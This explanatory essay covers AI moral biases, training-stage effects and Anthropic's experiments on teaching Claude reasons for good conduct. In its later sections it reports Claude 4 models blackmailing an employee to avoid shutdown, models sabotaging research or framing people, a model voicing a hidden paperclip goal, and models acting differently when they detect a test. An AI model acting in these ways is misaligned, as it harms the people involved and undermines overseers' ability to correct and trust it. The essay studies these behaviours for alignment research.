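*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from an action. The researchers gave 285 people and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In further studies with 474 and 491 people, most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question.

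404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model biased toward saying no does so both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call.

Asking the question both ways makes it possible to measure the two biases separately. If a is the share of "yes" answers when the question proposes acting, and r is the share when it proposes doing nothing, then

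support for acting = (a + 1 − r) / 2

excess of "no" answers = (1 − a − r) / 2

Suppose a model says yes 20% of the time when asked whether to act, and yes 50% of the time when asked whether to do nothing. Counting a "no" to doing nothing as support for acting, its average support for acting is 35%. It also answers "no" 65% of the time across the two questions, 15 percentage points above half. Asking only the first question would put its support for acting at 20% and overestimate its omission bias.

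Models also differ greatly in how often they recommend acting in a moral dilemma. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports two models' answers to 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people but kills one. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to format changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

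Human techniques might help with omission bias, since people have it too. But when Hills asked ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" about a dilemma of this kind, it first listed better-known moral biases and named omission bias only after Hills repeated the question. Psychology offers no remedy for the "no" bias because people don't have it. A user can instead ask the question both ways and distrust the advice if the two answers conflict.

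Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, the version trained on choices from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that post-training for use as a chatbot produced the biases.

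Itzhak and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own sets of example requests and answers and on each other's. They repeated this three times with different random settings to account for chance, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same later training. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly models fall into groups, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by later training scored 0.028. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

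Both scores are low, so pretraining explains only part of the pattern. OLMo and T5 have different network designs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of design from that of the pretraining text. The later training was also lighter than usual, which may have reduced its influence.

The two studies asked different questions, so their conclusions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias appears before or after post-training, whereas Itzhak and colleagues asked what makes models' biases differ. In one test of belief bias, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero after pretraining. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the training examples, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. Post-training thus seems able to bring out a bias whose direction depends on the pretrained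 model. Itzhak and colleagues trained models only on example answers, so their results provide little evidence about training on people's ratings. Maier thinks such ratings can't be relied on to detect these biases.

A much larger comparison supports the view that post-training makes models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how well models predicted each response. Pretrained models nearly always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and was largest for reasoning and language tasks.

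A model can become less human-like without becoming less biased, because it may exaggerate a human bias or acquire a new one, such as the tendency to say "no". Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that post-training teaches models to give unbiased answers when asked directly but leaves the underlying associations in place. They want developers to give researchers copies of models from each stage of training, which would let them test this claim directly.

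Anyone choosing a remedy therefore has to check for the failure in the version of the model that people will use. Evidence from a pretrained model or an older generation may show a fault that post-training has since removed, and fail to show one that it has added.

### Comparisons that would identify the cause

To find out whether a psychological technique helps for the reason it helps people, an investigator has to compare it with more than an unchanged prompt. Suppose that four versions of a revision prompt gave these average bias scores (the numbers are invented):

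| Prompt | Bias score |
|---|---|
| No revision | 15 |
| "Revise your answer", with neutral text as long as the technique | 11 |
| "Revise your answer to remove bias", with the same neutral text | 6 |
| "Revise your answer to remove bias", with the technique | 5 |

Of the 10-point improvement between the first and last rows, a second attempt with more text accounts for 4 points, a direct instruction for 5 and the technique for only 1. If we compared only those two rows, the technique would appear to account for all 10 points. Neither Hills nor Raj and colleagues included the conditions in the two middle rows, so their results can't show how much the psychological content contributed.

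The neutral text is an important control because extra text alone can change a model's biases. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring, and wrote each question at five levels of detail. More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased the tendency to attribute people's behaviour to their character by up to 8.8%. The added text also gave the models useful context, so a good control should be relevant to the task and as long as the text it is compared with.

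Merely mentioning bias in a prompt may also reduce it. According to the University of Warwick, a team led by Professor Geva found that models imitate human biases less when they detect a test for bias. A prompt that warns about stereotypes makes such a test easy to detect. The bias could then return in ordinary use, when the prompt contains no warning.

Huang and colleagues used a stricter comparison to study models' internal activity. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same structure and the same mental shortcut, but one prompt recommended the shortcut and the other warned against it. Comparing models' answers to such pairs would control for prompt length and for the mention of a bias. The comparison would still need a neutral prompt, because a difference between the answers could mean that one prompt increased the bias or that the other reduced it.

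If a technique still did better than the direct instruction, the investigator could vary the condition it depends on in people. For positive contact, one prompt might have the model recall working with a good colleague from the group, and another might describe the same colleague without claiming the model had met them. If both worked equally well, the effect would come from the description rather than the supposed experience.

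Researchers could also test the techniques on a bias that is hard to notice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English when dialect was the only clue to a person's race. Two of the five techniques begin by identifying a stereotype, but a prompt that signals race only through dialect doesn't state one. If these two techniques work by helping a model recognise and correct stereotypes, they should reduce this bias much less unless the prompt draws attention to the dialect.

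Some remedies avoid this difficulty because they don't require people or models to correct their own bias. For example, employers sometimes hide applicants' names from the people who read their applications. This can work for both people and models, because a name can't influence a reader who never sees it. It fails for both when something else in the application, such as a school or a club, reveals the same information.

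## Learning in childhood and a good upbringing

A prompt that warns about stereotypes works for one conversation at best, so people who want to give an AI system a good character look to its training. The natural comparison is with raising a child, since a good upbringing should last a lifetime. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that this comparison rests on a mistake he called the detached lever fallacy.

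### The stolen lever

The name comes from a science-fiction programme that Yudkowsky had only heard about. The heroes have to steer carefully through asteroid belts, while their alien enemies can dematerialise their ships and fly straight through. When the heroes capture an alien ship, the captain finds a lever on its bridge and decides that it must make the ship dematerialise. He pries it off and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too.

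A real lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thought people make the captain's mistake because they notice what varies. They see the lever move, but the machinery is hidden and always there. Similarly, people see that some parents are kinder than others and that their children often turn out differently. It's easy to give the parents all the credit, because whatever in a child's brain responds to kindness is hidden and nearly every child has it.

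Yudkowsky compared the effect of a good upbringing to the way cold weather makes some animals grow a thicker coat. The cold has this effect only because the animals can sense it and respond by growing fur. A lizard lacks that response, so it grows no fur in the same weather. Yudkowsky suggested that people, likewise, may have evolved to return kindness for kindness because this helped their ancestors cooperate. An AI built only to make as many paperclips as possible has no such response, so it would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

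The argument is an early version of the dependency check. An outsider can copy kind treatment, but the effect of that treatment depends causally on an evolved response.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI like a child would not be enough, but asked whether a grown AI would still depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky replied that it would, in whatever way its programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment. These positions are compatible, because an AI's upbringing can matter a great deal without affecting the AI as it would affect a child.

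Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where he assumes that somebody has to build each response deliberately. He asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, rules that make an AI come to resent bad treatment. A response to cold weather does need extra parts, but a general ability can be simpler than a limited one. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. A general learner might likewise pick up a response to kindness from its data without a programmer planning it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what a system must have from the start and what it can learn.

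### Learning a language young

Language is a good subject for such experiments because researchers can decide what a neural network reads first. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some of the sentences had clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when it had to learn the full language from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also learned the full language without this ordering when he limited its memory to a few words at first and then extended it. Young children also have limited memories, and Elman suggested that this might help them learn grammar.

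Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce this benefit in 1999. Their networks learned well from the full language, and starting with simple sentences became a disadvantage when the language had more realistic restrictions on which nouns went with which verbs. They suggested that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its initial connection values were too close to zero. If so, starting small made up for poor initial values, and its success in that network is no reason to think it helps children.

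A second comparison concerns the age at which people learn a language. People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient in it than those who start earlier. People who emigrate after childhood also tend to keep their first language, whereas a child who emigrates can lose it completely. In one study, Korean-born people adopted by French families did not recognise Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Psychologists call these critical period effects and usually attribute them to a loss of plasticity, the brain's ability to change.

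Researchers disagree about why plasticity falls with age. Some think the brain matures on an inherited timetable, while others think learning itself makes a brain or a network harder to change. The second idea came partly from early neural networks. In a common design, each unit has an activity a between 0 and 1, and the size of a learning step is proportional to a(1 − a). This is 0.25 for a unit at 0.5 and about 0.01 for a unit at 0.99, so the same error changes the first unit's connections about 25 times as much. As training on a first language pushes more units towards 0 or 1, the network could have more trouble learning a second.

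If learning alone always had this effect, language models should show it too. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The researchers trained new copies on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English, going through each text six times. The copies in the table below all got at least that much of both languages, but in different orders. English came second when the researchers measured second-language learning and first when they measured forgetting, so they could use the same English tests for both.

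| Order of training | Comparable person | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages mixed from the start | Bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than when learned later | About as good as the second |
| First language, then only the second | Emigrant who stops using the first language | Good | Almost entirely lost |
| First language, then both mixed | Emigrant who keeps using the first language | Worse than without the mixing in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |

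Unlike in humans, a late start did not harm the models' second language, and long experience with the first language did not protect it. Constantinescu and colleagues then trained the models on each text 48 times instead of six, which should have given the first language more time to become established, but the models still lost much of it.

### Adding what the models lacked

These results alone don't explain why the models differ from people. The reason may be that the models don't lose plasticity as people do, but they also read text without hearing speech, have no wish to fit in with classmates and use a very different kind of network. The logic and cup-tilting tasks left the same uncertainty, because nobody had tried to supply the missing condition.

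Constantinescu and colleagues did try. After the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that it relied on. The model then had to minimise

loss on the second language + λ × ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the first language, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's predictions in the first language depend on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 20, changing a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 10 if F is 4 but only 0.1 if F is 0.04 (these values of F are invented). The model can therefore still learn, but mainly by changing weights that matter little to the first language.

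With this penalty, both human effects appeared. The models kept much more of their first language and learned the second much less well. Even 48 passes through the English text produced little further improvement. A stronger penalty preserved the first language almost perfectly but made the second almost impossible to learn.

Adding a missing dependency is strong evidence because everything else stays the same. If a dark lamp lights up with a new bulb, the fuse and the switch must have been working. Likewise, the models still had no ears and no classmates when the effects appeared, so those differences from people can't have prevented the effects before. Comparing ordinary models with people could never have shown this.

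The experiment has a limitation that the lamp doesn't. Engineers invented this penalty to stop networks forgetting, and Constantinescu and colleagues chose a strength at which the models ended up about equally good at both languages. The models were therefore almost certain to keep more of the first language, and it was not very surprising that their performance in the second suffered. The result shows that a loss of plasticity is enough to produce both effects, but something else could produce them in people.

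A test with 11 other first languages or kinds of text, including the programming language Java, gave a less predictable result. Without the penalty, a first language related to English gave no clear advantage on a test of English grammar, and Java helped more than most human languages did. With the penalty, related languages seemed to help. Nobody had adjusted the penalty to produce this effect, but the differences were small, and some may be due to chance.

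Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that experience doesn't inevitably cause a critical period, and they call their evidence for an inherited cause weak. One detail of the training could change the first conclusion. Developers normally make a model's learning steps smaller as training goes on, which reduces its plasticity. The researchers reset the steps to a larger size before training on the second language, as is standard, and acknowledge that this may have restored plasticity. A model whose steps had kept shrinking might have shown a critical period without any penalty. The models' grammar was also imperfect. They chose the grammatical sentence about 75% of the time on a test where people agree with the answers 89% of the time.

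The advice that people should start a second language young gives no reason to put that language early in a model's training. A model has the opposite problem, because later lessons can erase earlier ones. For the same reason, the effects of a good upbringing early in training may not last.

### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject of upbringing in a 2022 online conversation with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. They discussed a child whose parents punish stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most children learn at least some of the first lesson, which grows into a real sense of ethics. Alexander asked why an AI should learn only the second and start stealing once nobody could stop it.

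Yudkowsky answered that children come with parts from which they can build morality, and that the right upbringing puts those parts together. Empathy may be one of them. He suggested that the brain predicts other people by pretending to be them, and that it was a small step in evolution for people also to feel some of what they imagined, as when someone winces at seeing a rock fall on another person's foot. An AI without these parts would not build the same morality from the same lessons.

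Alexander proposed a simpler explanation that needs no special mechanism. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when it is safe", but is bad at judging when it is safe and so gets caught. "Never steal" works better, so the child adopts it and never tests it again. This could happen in any learner that starts out clumsy and later stops experimenting.

Yudkowsky rejected this story mainly on two grounds. One was that the Soviet Union had tried to raise a new kind of selfless person and failed. That failure is evidence against the idea that children can become anything, but we can learn little from it about which traits they inherit, and it didn't come from a controlled experiment.

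His other ground was Peter Wason's card task, on which people do much better when the rule is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers. According to Yudkowsky, the usual explanation is an inborn ability to detect cheating. Results on models weaken this inference. All four reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested also did better on rules about what someone must do, although none of them evolved to detect cheats. A system can therefore have the pattern without inheriting it. People may still have an inborn ability, though, and the models may have learned the pattern from them.

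Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy the relevant structure of the brain, give it the same experiences as a child and get the same result. Yudkowsky thought not, and roughly calculated how much of the genome specifies the brain's design. The human genome has 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, the design takes up only about 7.5 megabytes. These shape how a child learns from a far larger amount of experience. Training a neural network adjusts a huge number of weights directly, and nothing in that process resembles evolution's slow selection of a small set of instructions.

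Alexander realised that he had been confusing two kinds of learning. In people, evolution supplies the parts over many generations, and childhood then uses them. In an AI, a single process has to do both. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion, though he did not expect human-level AI to come entirely from systems that learn this way. He had warned at the start of the conversation that an AI developing like a child in one or three respects would not be enough to save humanity.

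### Characters learned from text

However, a model's training has two stages, and the first uses text written by people shaped by both evolution and a childhood. That text might supply some of the parts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a version of this idea, which other researchers had proposed earlier.

If Linda asks David in a story to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what both of them want and know to predict what David does. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, which makes the model more like an author than like any one character. Post-training then picks out and refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers users.

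If this is right, Yudkowsky's lever may have some machinery behind it after all. To give the Assistant a dislike of stealing, post-training would only have to make it more like the many characters who already have one.

According to the theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious (all the numbers are invented). The model is then trained on an example in which the Assistant slips a security flaw into a program without being asked. A helpful character would do this 0.1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of malice rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or 83%. If the user had asked for a flawed program, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the probability would stay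 at 1%. The theory predicts that training has a similar effect, although it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

Experiments fit that prediction. Models trained to write insecure code when the prompts don't ask for it also start expressing a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

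Another team examined GPT-4o's internal activity after training of this kind had made it misbehave. They found a pattern that also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. This is better evidence than a similarity in behaviour, because the researchers changed the proposed cause.

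The characters a model learns from human writing include bad ones and fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training had encouraged this. The model probably got the idea from stories and essays about dangerous AI, in which paperclips are a common example.

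Most of these findings were known before Marks and colleagues wrote, so their theory explains them more than it predicts them. The theory is also hard to refute, because it can attribute human-like behaviour to the character the model is portraying and strange behaviour to a poor portrayal. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out correctly that 3 + 5 is 8 and then answered "No" when asked to confirm it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character, which may be true. They also warn that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, and they say they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers.

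A model that can portray a kind person also doesn't necessarily have what makes a person kind. In Yudkowsky's account of empathy, people wince at another's injury because they already dislike pain, and the brain reuses that dislike. A model can learn from stories that people wince, even if it has no dislike of pain to reuse. The failure check has to test whether the model's version of kindness works in the same situations as a person's.

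### Teaching reasons to Claude

Anthropic had a practical reason to try something like moral education. In one of its tests, a model has access to a fictional company's emails, which show that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this.

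They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model could take actions, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. A related test supports this explanation: Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then used three tests to measure how often it gave in to the temptation to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

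| Added training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists very similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such discussion | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI gives thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

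The small effect of the first set of examples is surprising. All of its roughly 10,000 examples showed the AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the tests. For the more successful sets, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to, for instance, think carefully about the role of AI and be open about its uncertainty. They then removed this instruction, so that the model in training saw only the better answers. (The "reasons" were explanations in the answer itself, since private reasoning was turned off.)

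The advice examples are the most interesting. In them, the user could gain something by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI only has to discuss what the user should do. Yet what the AI learned from them carried over to tests in which the AI itself had something to lose and could act.

In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. So the improvement depended on what the answers said, and training on advice about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself.

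It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The hidden instructions also told the model to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, so the better answers probably expressed different values as well as explaining them more fully. The researchers did check that the result wasn't due to the number of examples, by repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 in each set.

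A second drawback of direct training was that it did less to prevent misbehaviour in situations unlike the tests. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. In the experiments, the model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere.

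### What stories add

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of an AI before it learned to be an assistant. They took a pretrained model, trained it on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

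A story's narrator can describe why a character acts and what the character thinks while deciding, which a record of good behaviour can't show. Many of these stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that set boundaries or dealt calmly with criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

This looks like a human technique that works on a model, but the experiment doesn't show why it worked. It didn't include a comparison with equally long stories about AIs that were kind but had no particular psychological skills. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

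The form of the text also mattered. The model learned the facts about its constitution less well when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. They suspect that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and that a chat in which the Assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it that the Assistant makes things up. Children don't usually learn their values better from an encyclopedia than from conversation, so the comparison with upbringing would have been a poor guide to which format to use.

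The advantage of the documents and stories survived when Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model further training with rewards, and the models continued to improve. However, this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier lessons, unlike the second language in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiment, which gave the model no reason to keep the first. A harder test would be to follow the stories with training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat under those conditions.

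Models also learned the lessons partly as facts about somebody else. Their answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or asked "what do you think", and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a pupil who can explain what a good person would do, but answers differently when asked for their own view, has learned something about ethics without fully adopting it.

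### Does the model learn as a child does?

Successes like these are not typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also helped write *The Persona Selection Model*, does not dismiss the idea that a model can have a character. The results on advice and stories are compatible with Lindsey's assessment, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples, and some barely worked despite looking as sensible as the successful ones.

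Children and models can both learn too narrow a lesson. A child may learn to avoid taking biscuits only when a parent is in the room, and a model may learn to avoid blackmailing people only in stories like the ones in its training. But this shared failure is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the task makes the mistake likely. Any set of examples fits many rules, and a learner that has seen only the examples can't tell which rule the teacher meant.

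Explanations help with that problem whoever the learner is, because they eliminate some of the possible rules. This may be why they worked on Claude, and it may be part of why parents explain themselves. The effect of parents' explanations may also depend on things that Claude's training did not include, such as the child's affection for the parents or an ability to feel another child's distress. The effect on people is also hard to measure, because parents who explain their rules may differ from other parents in many ways, and their children inherit their genes.

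The dependency check is therefore incomplete, but an investigator could extend it by changing the reasons and keeping the actions the same. Two sets of training examples could show the same AI refusing the same bribes and threats. In one set it would explain that blackmail wrongs the victim, and in the other that blackmailers usually get caught. The investigator would then test a model trained on each set in a situation where nobody could find out. If only the second model gave in, the reasons would have determined which rule the model learned, and the experiment would answer Alexander's question about stealing for that model. If both behaved the same, the explanations would probably have helped for some other reason, such as making the Assistant sound like a more thoughtful character.

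The investigator would have to make sure the models believed nobody was watching, and judge them by their actions rather than their stated reasons. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Anthropic's researchers increasingly need to examine a model's internal activity to find out why it misbehaved.

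A second experiment could test whether it matters that the lessons come early. One copy of a model would read the stories before its chat training and another would read them afterwards. If the late reader turned out just as well, "upbringing" would be a misleading word for the stories' effect. The investigator could also use the penalty from the language experiment once the model had learned to behave well, and then reward the model for cheating. With less plasticity, the model might keep its character as the models in that experiment kept their first language, but it would probably also become worse at learning anything new.
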